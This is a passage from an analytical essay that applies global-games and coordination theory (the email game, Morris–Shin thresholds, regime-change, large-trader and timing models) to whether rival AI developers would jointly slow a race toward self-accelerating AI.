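*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that players can know a lot about each other's knowledge and still behave quite differently than they would under common knowledge. In its example, only one player learns which of two games they are playing, and the players' computers exchange messages that may get lost.

Using the numbers from the AI example, suppose that θ is equally likely to be 2 or 5 and that only developer A learns which. If θ is 5, A's computer automatically sends a message to B's computer, which sends back a confirmation. A's computer then confirms that confirmation, and the exchange continues until a message is lost. Each message has a 1 percent chance of being lost. Each developer sees only how many messages its own computer has sent.

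If B receives nothing, there is a 99 percent chance that θ is 2. A races when θ is 2, so B races too. Suppose instead that A's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either A's message or B's reply got lost. A's message is slightly more likely to be the one lost, because B could reply only if it arrived. A therefore thinks it slightly more likely than not that B received nothing and will race. Slowing at θ = 5 requires 60 percent confidence that B will slow, so A races as well.

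The same reasoning applies to B after one reply, to A after two messages, and so on. Both developers race even after fifty messages, when both know that θ is 5, know that the other knows it, and so on for dozens of levels. More reliable messages would not change this. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on the same game, shows that the conclusion also holds with more realistic timing and with more than two players who meet in public but never all at once.

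Noisy readings have a similar effect. Morris and Shin show that players with small enough errors can be almost certain of a fact, almost certain that the other is almost certain, and so on for any number of levels chosen in advance, yet still be too far from common knowledge to change what they do. Two developers that both read 5 still race, even though they can be almost certain in this way that θ exceeds 2.5.

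Greater danger reduces the difficulty. If the two possible values of θ were 2 and 10, slowing at θ = 10 would require only 25 percent confidence. A developer that thought its rival had slightly less than a 50 percent chance of having received its message could then reasonably slow down. Missing confirmations rule out joint slowing only when θ is below c + s, the same threshold that noisy readings produce.

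### How far the result depends on the form of the uncertainty

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, use a variant of Rubinstein's game to show that small uncertainty can also favour slowing over racing. Suppose that half of all messages get lost, and that the alternative to θ = 5 is 25 instead of 2. If B receives nothing, there is a two-thirds chance that θ is 25. Slowing is then best whatever the rival does, so B slows down. If A has sent one message and had no reply, it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that B received nothing and will slow. That is more than the 60 percent A needs, so A slows too, and the same reasoning applies after every later message. If the alternative is 2 and the rate of loss is the same, both developers always race.

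After a long exchange, the developers have the same beliefs in both versions about θ, about each other's beliefs, and so on through many levels. But they choose differently in one version than in the other, because of a possibility that both developers have already ruled out.

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this is a general feature of games. If an action is reasonable, a slight change in the players' beliefs can make it the only reasonable one. To be sure that θ* = c + s is the right threshold, an outside observer would therefore have to know the developers' beliefs at every level.

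There are two main replies. First, the reversed example starts with a 50 percent chance that θ is 25, so it resembles a game with θ = 5 only after the messages have gone through. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris required the alternative to be unlikely from the outset. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that uncertainty of that kind can still make the risk-dominant choice the only reasonable one, but not its opposite. Second, Penta (2013) objects that the theorem is often an unnecessarily demanding test because it drops every assumption about payoffs that the players might hold in common.

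The theorem also requires that each action be the best choice in some possible state of the world, whatever the rival does. If q is zero, there is no such state for slowing, so slowing has no counterpart to the case in which θ might have been 25. Doubts about the rival's evidence can then spread racing but not slowing.

Which reply is persuasive for AI depends on whether developers agree about how their evidence arises. Weinstein and Yildiz accept the usual approach when players receive signals from a process that everyone understands, and criticize its use when no such process exists. The usual approach would fit developers fairly well if they had used the same tests for years and had seen how often the results were misleading. AI that speeds up its own development is too new for such a record, so c + s is better treated as a benchmark than as a prediction.

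### Whether developers must reason through many steps

The table of rounds might suggest that the threshold matters only to developers with unlimited patience for logic. After two rounds, a developer with a reading between 3.6 and 17.5 still has no answer. Morris and Shin, however, give a simple rule that leads to the same choice as the full argument:

1. Estimate θ from the private reading.
2. Treat every possible split of the other players between the two actions as equally likely. With one rival, this means a 50 percent chance that it slows.
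3. Choose the action with the higher expected payoff.

A developer that follows this rule switches from racing to slowing when its reading reaches 6. Its belief about its rival is correct only at that threshold. At a reading of 10 with small errors, it should be almost certain that its rival will slow. The rule still gives the right choice there, because greater confidence would only strengthen the case for slowing.

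However, a developer need not think its rival is equally likely to slow down or not, and the threshold depends on this belief. A developer that always gave its rival a 70 percent chance of slowing would switch at about 4.2, and one that always gave it a 30 percent chance would wait until about 8.9.

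## How the precision of private and shared evidence moves the threshold

The threshold of 6 assumes that each developer's error in reading θ is negligible. Real evidence about self-acceleration contains larger errors, and some of it is public, meaning that every developer sees it and knows that the others do. Private noise moves the threshold only slightly, but public evidence can move it much further and, if precise enough, bring back both equilibria of the stag hunt.

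### Private noise alone

Suppose each reading equals θ plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and the developers know nothing else about θ. A developer whose reading is exactly at the threshold x* still gives its rival a 50 percent chance of slowing down. But its best estimate of θ now depends on what the rival does. The rival slows only if its own reading is above x*, and a high reading is evidence that θ is high. With normal errors, the developer should expect θ to be x* + σ/√π if the rival slows and x* − σ/√π if the rival races. It is indifferent when

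½[(1 − q)(x* + σ/√π) − c] + ½[q(x* − σ/√π) − s] = 0

which gives

x* = c + s − (1 − 2q)σ/√π

With q = 0.2, c = 2 and s = 4, the threshold is 6 when σ is close to zero. It falls by about 0.34 for each unit increase in σ, to about 5.7 when σ is 1 and about 5.0 when σ is 3.

Noise lowers the threshold because the rival tends to slow when slowing is most valuable. At σ = 3, a developer with a reading of 5.0 expects θ to be about 6.7 if its rival slows and 3.3 if its rival races. The developer gives the higher estimate more weight because joining a rival's slowdown averts 80 percent of the damage, while slowing alone averts 20 percent.

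If q is above one half, the effect reverses. Slowing alone then averts more damage than joining a slowdown, and the developer would be alone mostly when θ is low. At q = 0.6 and σ = 3, the threshold is about 6.3. Iachan and Nenov (2014), in *Information Quality and Crises in Regime-Change Games*, derive a similar condition for a broad class of games in which a crisis occurs if enough people attack. Worse information makes a crisis more likely when the underlying state affects the payoff from a successful attack more than the payoff from a failed one.

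Noisier readings can lower the threshold and still leave the developers worse off, because the two may then choose differently. At θ = 5, developers with almost perfect readings both race and lose 4 each. With noise of σ = 3, each has about a 50 percent chance of slowing, so one slows alone about half the time, and the average loss falls only slightly, to about 3.2 each. At θ = 7, developers with almost perfect readings both slow and lose nothing, but with σ = 3 they lose about 2.7 each on average.

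### Adding a public forecast

Now suppose both developers also see a public forecast of θ, such as the result of a published evaluation. The forecast is y, and its error has a standard deviation of τ (tau). A belief about θ that both held from the start would have the same effect. Each developer combines the forecast with its own reading x, giving more weight to the more precise of the two:

best estimate of θ = (τ²x + σ²y)/(σ² + τ²)

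If σ is 1 and τ is 4, a developer gives its own reading sixteen times as much weight as the forecast. Even so, a forecast of 3 for θ raises the threshold from 5.7 to 6.6.

Only a small part of this rise comes from the developer's own estimate of θ. The forecast lowers that estimate slightly, so the developer needs a reading of 5.8 instead of 5.7 to reach the same estimate as before. The rest comes from what the developer expects its rival to do. A developer with a reading of 6.6 and a forecast of 3 should suspect that its own reading is somewhat too high and that its rival's is lower. It gives its rival only a 44 percent chance of slowing, so it needs stronger evidence of danger before it slows.

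The table shows the thresholds for σ = 1, calculated from the payoffs in the example.

| Public forecast of θ | Standard deviation of its error | Threshold for a developer's own reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 9 | 4 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 1 | −1.0, 6.1 or 34 |

Raising the vague forecast from 3 to 9 lowers the threshold by about 1.9. If the forecast affected only beliefs about θ, the threshold would fall by about 0.4. Morris and Shin call the ratio of these two effects the publicity multiplier, and here it is about 5. They use it to explain why financial markets seem to overreact to central bank announcements that contain little news. A trader who cares what other traders will do has good reason to react to an announcement they have all heard.

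There is also indirect evidence from advertising. Michael Chwe found that advertisers pay an unusually high price per viewer during the Super Bowl, and that those who do mostly sell products that people want more if others buy them too, such as computers or beer. Super Bowl viewers know that many others are watching, which helps sell these products more than it helps sell batteries.

The multiplier implies that a public evaluation can influence AI developers more than an equally accurate private one. This works in both directions, so a reassuring public result makes developers more reluctant to slow even if their own evidence is alarming and much more precise.

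### When both equilibria return

The last row of the table has three thresholds because the public forecast is as precise as each private reading. Each threshold is an equilibrium, meaning a developer does best by using it if its rival uses it too.

Suppose the forecast is 6 and the rival slows at any reading above −1. A developer that reads −1 estimates θ at 2.5 and is almost certain that its rival has read something higher and will slow, which is just enough to make slowing worthwhile at that θ. Suppose instead that the rival slows only above 34. A developer that reads 34 estimates θ at 20 and is almost certain that its rival has read something lower and will race, but at that θ slowing alone is no better or worse than racing. Readings as extreme as −1 or 34 would almost never occur with a forecast of 6, so in practice developers using the lower threshold always slow and those using the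 higher one always race. The middle threshold is fragile, because a small change in what each developer expects of the other pushes both towards one of the extremes.

With a forecast of 6 and σ = 1, the additional equilibria appear when τ falls below about 2.2. The number of equilibria depends on how precise the public forecast is compared with the private readings. If τ stays at 1 but σ falls below about 0.2, there is a single threshold again. More precise private evidence makes each developer rely more on its own reading, which its rival cannot see, so each can infer less from the public forecast about what the other will do.

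Morris and Shin derive the exact dividing line for their example with two investors and a project of uncertain quality θ. There is a single threshold for every possible public forecast if

(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π

If the left side is larger, some forecasts produce several equilibria. In the investment example, with σ = τ = 1, the left side is about 0.67, far below the limit of about 6.3, so the investors have a single threshold. The same errors produce three thresholds in the AI example because the payoffs are on a different scale. A one-unit change in θ affects the case for investing as much as the other player's choice does. In the AI example at θ = 6, the rival's choice changes the advantage of slowing by 5.6, while a one-unit change in θ changes it by only 0.5 on average.

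Morris and Shin also give a version for general payoffs and many players. It guarantees a single threshold if σ²/τ⁴ is below 2π(ε/K)², where ε is the smallest effect a unit of θ can have on the incentive to act and K is the largest effect other players' choices can have on that incentive. The more a developer's decision depends on its rivals' choices, the less public evidence it takes to bring back both equilibria.

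### Why the order of limits matters

If either the private or the public errors shrink towards zero, each developer eventually knows θ almost exactly, but the outcome depends on which errors shrink. There is a single threshold at 6 if only the private errors vanish, whereas both equilibria return wherever θ is between 2.5 and 20 if only the public errors do.

*Public Information, Private Information and the Multiplicity of Equilibrium* (Hellwig, 2000) objects to the earlier uniqueness results on this basis. If perfect common knowledge is the limit of increasingly precise evidence, and some of that evidence is public and informative, several equilibria can survive. *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games* (Hellwig, 2002) shows that the common-knowledge equilibria return if the variance of the public signal falls towards zero faster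 than the square root of the variance of the private signals. For example, if the private variance falls by a factor of 100, the public variance has to fall by more than a factor of 10. Public evidence can therefore improve more slowly than private evidence and still restore both equilibria.

Hellwig explains this with common p-belief, a weaker form of common knowledge. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone believes it this strongly, and so on. The same rate of improvement determines whether common p-belief approaches common knowledge, and precise private readings alone are not enough.

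Public evidence can also affect behaviour when it no longer affects anyone's estimate of θ. Morris and Shin shrink both kinds of error together, keeping σ² at a fixed multiple of τ⁴. Each player's own reading then becomes so much more precise than the public signal that players ignore the public signal when estimating θ. Yet if the multiple is 4 and the public signal has a value of one third, their formula gives an investment threshold of about 0.7 instead of 0.5. (Their text gives 0.7 for a multiple of 1, but the formula gives about 0.57 in that case.) Each player expects the other's reading to be very slightly lower than its own, and at the threshold this is enough to discourage investment.

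Very precise public evidence of danger would therefore make a joint slowdown possible, though not certain, at values of θ as low as 2.5. Public evidence might come from outside tests or from rivals' visible choices, which are harder to interpret because they depend on the rivals' private evidence.

### When enough of the frontier must slow

With more than two developers, a slowdown may succeed without everyone taking part. Economists model such situations as regime-change games, in which a status quo collapses if a large enough share of players acts against it. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) studies speculators who can force a government to abandon a fixed exchange rate by selling the currency. A weak currency falls even if nobody attacks, and a strong one isn't worth attacking. In between, the currency is "ripe for attack", and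 an attack succeeds only if enough speculators join.

One global-games model was developed to explain why currencies can remain vulnerable for a long time before an attack. European exchange rates had been vulnerable for at least two years before the crises of the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year. With perfect information, the model could not explain the timing. When each speculator has slightly different information about the economy, the model has a single critical level of economic strength below which the currency falls.

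For AI, the status quo is the race. Let r be the share of the frontier, measured for example by computing power, that must slow down for the slowdown to succeed. If A is the share that does slow, the success condition is

A ≥ r

Here r measures how hard the race is to stop, and each developer has its own noisy estimate of it. Suppose a developer's payoff is 0 if it races, 1 − k if it joins a slowdown that succeeds, and −k if it joins one that fails. k is what a developer gives up by slowing down, measured relative to the gain from success, so greater danger lowers k by making success more valuable.

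A developer at the threshold treats every share of slowing developers as equally likely, so it gives the slowdown a 1 − r chance of success. It is indifferent when this chance equals k. The slowdown therefore succeeds whenever r is below 1 − k. If k is 0.3, it succeeds when less than 70 percent of the frontier has to slow. A slowdown that needed 80 percent would fail, although it would succeed if everyone joined.

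Lukyanov solves an example of this kind in which the errors are evenly spread between −σ and σ. With k = 0.3, developers slow if they read r as below 0.74 when σ is 0.1, and below 0.78 when σ is 0.2. The slowdown succeeds up to r = 0.7 in both cases. Noise does not affect the outcome because the payoffs from success and failure do not depend on r.

Developers that are certain to slow make success more likely. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) includes citizens who attack the regime whatever their own evidence. If developers that are similarly certain to slow control 20 percent of the frontier, and the others know this, the limit rises from 70 to 76 percent. It rises by less than 20 points because, at the original limit, 70 percent of that group would have slowed anyway.

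Public evidence can bring back several equilibria in this game too. In Lukyanov and Yosifov's currency-attack model, a single threshold is guaranteed, as long as no large investor defends the currency, if

public precision/√(private precision) < √(2π) ≈ 2.5

Precision is one divided by the variance. If developers' private estimates of r have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their precision is 100, so the public precision must stay below about 25 to guarantee a single threshold. A public estimate with a standard deviation of 30 points meets this condition, with a precision of about 11, while one with a standard deviation of 15 points has a precision of about 44 and can produce several thresholds.

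The condition no longer guarantees a single threshold if a large investor may be secretly defending the currency. Lukyanov and Yosifov's example has three equilibria even though the ratio is below 0.001.

The currency model also assumes that only those who take part in a successful attack profit from it, but a successful AI slowdown would also protect developers that kept racing. A developer too small to affect the outcome would do best to race while others slowed, unless joining the slowdown brought a separate benefit, such as access to computing power denied to racers. The regime-change form therefore fits AI best if participants receive such benefits or if a single developer is large enough to decide whether the slowdown succeeds.

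## A few large and unequal developers

Most regime-change models assume countless small players, none of whom can affect the outcome alone. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and they differ in size, in the quality of their evidence and in how much they would lose by falling behind. The model can still have a single threshold if each developer's evidence is private. However, that threshold rises with the number of developers, and if there are three or more unequal developers, it can depend on whose evidence is better.

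### Several equal developers

Suppose three identical developers each get their own equally noisy reading of θ. A developer whose reading is exactly at the threshold can't tell whether its reading is the highest, middle or lowest of the three, so it should think it equally likely that none, one or both of its rivals will slow. The rivals' choices aren't independent, because both are reading the same θ. If θ is higher than the developer's own reading suggests, both rivals will probably slow.

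To find the threshold, suppose the first developer to slow averts 10 percent of the damage, the second another 30 percent and the third the remaining 60 percent. A developer that slows loses 4 units of position if both rivals race, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does.

| Rivals that slow | Advantage of slowing over racing | At θ = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1θ − 4 | −3.1 |
| 1 | 0.3θ − 3 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6θ − 2 | 3.4 |

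The three advantages average zero at θ = 9, so the threshold is 9, compared with 6 for two developers. At θ = 8, three developers all race, and each gains 1 from faster progress but suffers damage of 8. If there were only two developers, both would slow at this θ and lose nothing.

The threshold doesn't depend on how the damage is divided among the three slowdowns. The shares always add up to 100 percent, so a developer that considers each number of slowing rivals equally likely expects to avert θ/n on average, where n is the number of developers. If C₀ is the cost in position of slowing when no rival slows, C₁ the cost when one does, and so on, the threshold is

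θ* = C₀ + C₁ + … + Cₙ₋₁

With two developers, the threshold is s + c, as before. If the cost falls evenly from 4 to 2 as more rivals slow, the threshold is 3n, or 15 for five developers. If one racing rival is enough to impose the full cost of 4, the threshold is 10 for three developers and 18 for five. The formula still requires strategic complements and a dominance region at the top.

In Morris and Shin's investment example, by contrast, the threshold stays at one half for any number of investors, because each investor keeps the whole return on its own investment. A developer that slows down bears the whole loss but shares the benefit with everyone. The comparison between two developers and three also holds θ fixed. If an additional developer makes a catastrophe more likely, θ rises along with the threshold.

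### Two developers with unequal exposure

Suppose there are two developers, A and B, and falling behind would hurt B more. A loses 4 if it slows alone, and B loses 8, while c is 2 and q is 0.2 for both. If each faced a rival just like itself, A's threshold for slowing would be 6 and B's would be 10.

Because the developers are unequal, the risk-dominance test has to use the products of their losses. Joint slowing is risk dominant if

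[(1 − q)θ − c]² > (s_A − qθ)(s_B − qθ)

At θ = 7, the left side is 3.6 × 3.6, or about 13, and the right side is 2.6 × 6.6, or about 17, so joint racing is risk dominant. At θ = 8, the products are about 19 and 15, so joint slowing is risk dominant. The two products are equal at about θ = 7.5, and both developers switch near that point when their errors are small. B's exposure raises A's switching point from 6 to about 7.5, even though A's own payoffs haven't changed, and A's readiness to slow lowers B's from 10 to about 7.5.

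To see why the thresholds converge, suppose that the errors are tiny and that A planned to switch to slowing at 6 and B at 9. With a reading of 6, A would be practically certain that B had also read about 6 and would race. A would lose 2.8 by slowing, so it would raise its threshold. With a reading of 8.9, B would be practically certain that A was slowing. B would gain about 5 by joining, so it would lower its threshold. These adjustments stop only when the thresholds are so close that the errors leave each developer unsure what the other will do.

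At θ = 7.5, A needs about 38 percent confidence that B will slow, and B needs about 62 percent confidence that A will. These figures must add up to 100 percent. When A's reading is exactly at its threshold, the chance A gives to B slowing equals the chance that B's reading is further above B's threshold than A's reading is above A's. The same holds with A and B swapped, and exactly one of the two readings is further above its threshold. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, B's threshold is about 0.4σ above A's, and this gap disappears as σ falls to zero. As Morris and Shin explain, Carlsson and van Damme's theorem covers unequal players like these, and the result doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed.

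### A leader and a laggard

Developers may also differ in how much danger they can avert. Suppose that a leader averts 40 percent of the damage by slowing alone and a laggard averts none, while c is 2 and s is 4 for both. The threshold is still 6. At that threshold, the leader would lose 4 by abandoning joint slowing and 1.6 by abandoning joint racing, and the laggard would lose 1.6 and 4. The product of the two developers' losses is therefore 6.4 in both cases. The two products are equal at c + s whatever share of the damage each developer can avert alone.

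The leader's share does matter for whether the downward argument can begin. To start for both developers, the argument needs only one that would slow alone because it can reduce the danger by itself. No evidence would persuade this laggard to slow alone, but the leader slows above θ = 10 whatever the laggard does. The laggard knows this and joins, and the argument then continues down to θ = 6.

The thresholds don't always converge. If the leader is so far ahead that it loses only 1 by slowing alone, it slows above θ = 2.5 regardless of what the laggard does. If the laggard could gain 6 by racing past a leader that has slowed, it slows only above θ = 10. Between 2.5 and 10, the leader slows and the laggard races, however precise their evidence is. This resembles the world that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calls Subversion.

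Developers' thresholds also stay different when one developer's slowdown makes another less willing to slow. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* proves that, as the noise vanishes, unequal players in such games switch at different readings, in an order set by the differences in their payoffs. For example, suppose one developer can avert 80 percent of the damage alone, and A gives up 4 by slowing alone while B gives up 5. A then slows at a reading of 5 and B at 10. Between those readings, B free-rides on A, which has less to lose by slowing.

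### One large developer among many small ones

*Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) studies how a single large trader affects a currency attack. The title refers to the financier George Soros, whom Malaysia's prime minister blamed during the Asian crisis of the late 1990s. The International Monetary Fund concluded in 1998 that hedge funds had followed other investors in that crisis rather than led them, but a later official study group could not agree on whether large traders had played a pivotal role.

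Their model adds one large trader, with its own private signal, to many small ones. In the AI case, the large trader is a leading developer that controls a sizeable share of the frontier. As before, r is the share of the frontier that must slow, and k is what a developer gives up by joining, relative to its gain from success. With only small developers and k = 0.3, the limit for r was 70 percent. The table shows how adding a leader changes that limit when everyone's evidence is very accurate but the leader's is much more or much less accurate than the others'.

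| Leader's evidence | Leader's share | Limit if choices are hidden | Limit if the leader visibly moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 20% | 76% | 100% |
| Much better | 40% | 82% | 100% |
| Much worse | 20% | 70% | 76% |
| Much worse | 40% | 74% | 82% |

When choices are hidden, a well-informed leader slows whenever its participation would make the slowdown succeed. Smaller developers don't have to worry that it will misjudge, so they slow at higher values of r than they would without it. A poorly informed leader might not slow when the others need it to, and if its share is no larger than k, it has no effect on the limit. Corsetti and colleagues conclude that a large trader makes attacks more likely mainly by making small traders more aggressive, not through its own trades.

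When signals are very accurate, better information for the leader always raises the limit. The effect of size is less regular. Making a small leader slightly larger can in principle lower the limit, though never below its level without a leader. In a simulation with equally accurate signals, the limit rose steadily with the large trader's size. Corsetti and colleagues also tested whether a poorly informed large trader could make small traders less aggressive. They found no such case but considered their simulations inconclusive.

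Letting the other developers see the leader's move makes a much larger difference. If the leader moves first and has much better evidence, the others ignore their own evidence and copy it. A slowdown can then succeed even if it requires every developer, and the leader's size no longer matters. But if the leader races, nobody slows. If the leader is poorly informed, the others still rely on their own evidence and learn from its move only whether its share of the frontier will be part of the slowdown. When such a leader has a 40 percent share and races, the others can succeed only if r is below 42 percent.

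In the model, the traders' incentives determine the order of moves. Small traders wait because they lose nothing by doing so and may learn something, while the large trader moves first to influence them. AI developers, however, lose something by waiting, and each is large enough that its rivals would take its choice into account.

A more serious problem in applying these results is that the large trader in the model wants the attack to succeed. Corsetti and colleagues point out that a large investor with money in the country would prefer no attack, though it might join one that seemed likely to happen anyway. Its presence would make attacks less likely. A leading AI developer that profits from the race may be more like this investor than like Soros. If it could secretly obstruct a slowdown, it might even restore multiple equilibria, as the defender does in Lukyanov and Yosifov's model.

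Corsetti and colleagues also suggest that the large trader could be a coalition of small traders that pool their money and information. Similarly, AI developers that shared their test results and decided together could act as a large, well-informed leader, even if none of them could alone.

### When the result depends on the noise

The large-trader model has a single equilibrium, which depends on the relative accuracy of the traders' signals. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2003) shows more generally that when players' choices are strategic complements, a single pattern of behaviour survives as the noise in their signals vanishes, for any number of players and actions. But that pattern may depend on the exact distribution of the noise, even when the noise is too small to matter for anyone's estimate of θ.

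Suppose, for example, that a leader has half of the frontier, two smaller developers have a quarter each, and a slowdown succeeds only if developers with at least three quarters of the frontier join. The leader needs at least one partner, and each smaller developer needs the leader. At its threshold, a smaller developer must believe that the leader will slow down with probability k, where k is again the cost of joining relative to the gain from success.

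If the leader's evidence is much less accurate than that of the two smaller developers, the smaller developers see almost the same thing and make the same choice. The leader can treat them as one partner, which slows with probability 1 − k when the leader is at its own threshold. The leader is indifferent when 1 − k = k, so the slowdown occurs if k is below 0.5.

If the leader's evidence is much more accurate than the smaller developers', their errors are independent, and the leader has two chances of finding a partner. Each smaller developer fails to slow with probability k, so both fail with probability k². The leader is indifferent when 1 − k² = k, so the slowdown occurs if k is below about 0.62. With equally accurate, normally distributed readings, the limit is about 0.58. If k is 0.55, whether these developers slow therefore depends entirely on whose tests are better, even though all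 of them know the danger almost exactly.

Such dependence can't arise among developers with identical payoffs. Frankel and colleagues' conditions cover any number of identical players with two choices, even if their evidence differs in quality. Morris and Shin illustrate this with three players, two of whom have much better evidence. If the three equal developers above had evidence like this, the less informed one would expect its rivals either both to slow or both to race, with roughly equal probability. Each of the other two would think it most likely that exactly one of its rivals would slow. The threshold would still be 9 despite these different beliefs.

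*Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann, 2013) lists which kinds of games are always independent of the noise. Games in which each player has two choices are on the list if there are only two players or if all players are identical, but not if there are three or more unequal players. Noise independence can still hold for particular payoffs, such as those of a joint project that fails unless everyone contributes. The paper shows that players contribute to such a project if their cost-to-benefit ratios add up to less than 1.

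If a slowdown averts nothing unless every developer joins, and each developer's cost of slowing is the same whatever the others do, this means that they slow when θ is above the sum of their costs. Three developers with costs of 2, 3 and 5, for example, slow when θ is above 10. Each developer must still be willing to slow regardless of the others if the evidence is extreme enough. But Basteck and colleagues prove that how extreme it must be, and the payoffs at that point, don't affect the choice at a given θ.

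The AI race probably has three or more unequal developers, and a slowdown would probably work partly even if some of them didn't join, so neither of these guarantees applies. Estimating the threshold would then require knowing how accurate each developer's evidence is relative to the others', as well as each developer's payoffs.

### A rival that takes the danger less seriously

Developers may also disagree systematically about what the evidence means. Suppose B counts the damage at half of A's estimate, either because it finds the same tests less alarming or because it is more willing to take risks. The developers are otherwise identical, with c = 2, s = 4 and q = 0.2. On A's scale, the threshold for slowing down would be 6 for two developers like A and 12 for two like B. If A and B face each other and each knows the other's view, the risk-dominance test gives a common threshold of about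 8.6.

A's decision depends on how B will act, so the threshold is the same whether B is sceptical or reckless. The remedies differ, because better tests might persuade a sceptical developer but would do little to make a reckless one less willing to take risks. A consistent test error doesn't change the threshold if everyone knows about it. For example, if B's tests always read 2 too low and B corrects for it, the threshold stays at 6.

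A mistaken reputation for recklessness can be as harmful as actual recklessness. Suppose B shares A's view, but A believes that B counts the damage at half and that B knows A believes this. A then waits to slow until θ reaches about 8.6. If B knows that A will wait, B waits too, because slowing alone at θ = 8 would leave it 2.4 worse off. Mistaken trust has the opposite effect. If B does count the damage at half but A believes that B shares its view, A slows once θ reaches 6. If B expects this, B joins, since it prefers joint slowing whenever θ is above 5.

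With a more extreme difference, the developers no longer start slowing at the same θ. If B counts only a tenth of the damage, it won't slow until θ reaches 25, even if A is certain to slow. A knows this, so it races until θ reaches 20, where slowing alone becomes worthwhile, and it slows alone between 20 and 25.

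## Choosing when to slow: waiting, learning and following

The threshold of 6 comes from a model in which two developers choose once, at the same time. Real developers can choose when to slow down, if at all, and can watch their rivals before deciding. A developer that expects its rival to follow will slow down on much weaker evidence. But developers that can wait for better evidence, or for someone else to go first, may put off a slowdown they would otherwise have joined.

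### When a rival can follow at once

Suppose developer A can slow first, and developer B sees this immediately and can respond. Once A has slowed, B's best choice is to slow too if θ is above 2.5. Above that point, A knows that slowing will lead to a joint slowdown, worth 0, while racing will leave both developers racing, worth 1 − θ. A therefore slows whenever θ is above 2.5, and the potential loss from slowing alone doesn't affect its choice because B will follow.

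Noise in the evidence barely changes this result. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and only A can go first, A slows at readings above about 2.4 and B follows at readings above about 1.7. B needs less evidence of its own because A's decision to slow is a sign of danger.

*Dynamic coordination games* (Gale, 1995) proves a similar result for any fixed number of firms. Each firm chooses when to make an investment that pays off only if enough others invest. Firms know the payoffs, see each move one period later and cannot undo an investment. Once enough of them have invested, the rest do so immediately. The firm whose investment would bring the total to that point can count on the rest following, so it invests too. The same reasoning works back to the first firm. As the period between moves shrinks to zero, every equilibrium approaches immediate investment by everyone.

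In the earlier example with three equal developers, the last one joins if θ is above about 3.3, so fast reactions could lower their threshold from 9 to about that level. In both examples, the remaining obstacle is that a racing developer profits when its rivals slow. This obstacle doesn't arise in Gale's model, where a firm that stays out gets nothing.

### How slow reactions raise the threshold

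B may need time to notice that A has slowed, check that the slowdown is real and change its own plans. Let L be the share of the remaining race that passes before B responds, and suppose that gains and damage build up evenly over time. A then slows alone for a share L of the race and together with B for the rest. This is better for A than joint racing if

θ > [(1 − L)g + Ls] / [1 − (1 − q)L]

A longer lag puts more weight on s. The table shows the lowest θ at which A is willing to go first and B is willing to follow.

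| Share of the race before B responds | Threshold for A to go first |
|---|---|
| 0 to 30% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 4.2 |
| 64% | 6.0 |
| 80% | 9.4 |
| 100% | 20 |

When the lag is 30 percent or less, B's willingness to follow determines the threshold. At a lag of 64 percent, A needs as much evidence to slow first as it would if both developers chose simultaneously. If B never responds, A is slowing alone.

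A fixed lag takes up a larger share of the remaining race as the end approaches. In Gan's 18-month scenario, a three-month lag is 17 percent of the remaining time at the start, half of it with six months left and all of it with three months left. The threshold for going first at those three points would be 2.5, 4.2 and 20. The true rise would be steeper, because half of the progress in that scenario comes in the last three months. Leading by example therefore works best early, when the evidence of self-acceleration is likely to be weakest.

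Any lag also gives each developer a reason to let the other slow first. In the example, the second to slow ends up 5L better off than the first, or half a unit if the lag is 10 percent of the race. Gale shows that when reactions take a fixed time, there are equilibria in which everyone waits, and the wait can grow with the number of players needed. If five developers had to slow and each took three months to react, all five might wait a year. There are also equilibria without delay, but long delay can be the only plausible outcome when there are many players, they see only how many others have invested, and each has a small chance of failing to act as planned. The danger is smaller with only a handful of frontier developers.

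Gale also suggests that players might make false announcements to encourage others, who would then wait for physical proof. Waiting for proof has the same effect as a longer reaction time. A developer that wanted its rivals to follow would therefore need to announce its slowdown and make it easy to check.

The risk of going first also depends on whether A can resume racing if B doesn't follow. Suppose θ is 5 and the lag is 10 percent of the race. If B follows, A gains 3.3 compared with joint racing. If B doesn't follow and A can never resume racing, A loses 3, so A gains on average from slowing first only if B is at least about 48 percent likely to follow. If A can resume racing after the lag, it loses only 0.3, and the required probability falls to about 8 percent. A short trial slowdown is therefore much easier to justify than a permanent one, as long as A loses little ground during the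 trial.

### Waiting to see how many others slow

A developer may also wait because its rivals' choices reveal something about the danger or how hard the race is to stop. Dasgupta (2001), in *Coordination, Learning, and Delay*, adds the option to wait to a model with very many small players. Each can invest early, invest late, or never invest. Investment is irreversible, and those who wait see a noisy measure of how many others invested early.

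As in the earlier regime-change example, let r be the share of the frontier that must slow and k the relative cost of joining. Let d be the share of the gain from success that a developer forgoes by joining late. When all observations are very accurate, a slowdown succeeds if

r < 1 − k² / [(k + d)(1 − d)]

With k = 0.3, the limit is 70 percent without an option to wait. With that option, it rises to 75 percent at d = 0.1 and 79 percent at d = 0.35, but is back to 75 percent at d = 0.6. When d = 0.35 and r is at the limit, about 54 percent of the frontier slows early and another 25 percent slows after seeing this.

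Waiting helps most when it carries a moderate penalty. If the penalty is close to zero, nearly everyone waits and few slow first. If it is too large, developers who didn't slow early no longer find it worthwhile to join. The benefit also depends on developers choosing their own timing. If half of them had to decide early and the other half late, with d still at 0.35, the limit would fall to 62 percent, because those in the early group who decided against slowing couldn't change their decision after seeing others slow.

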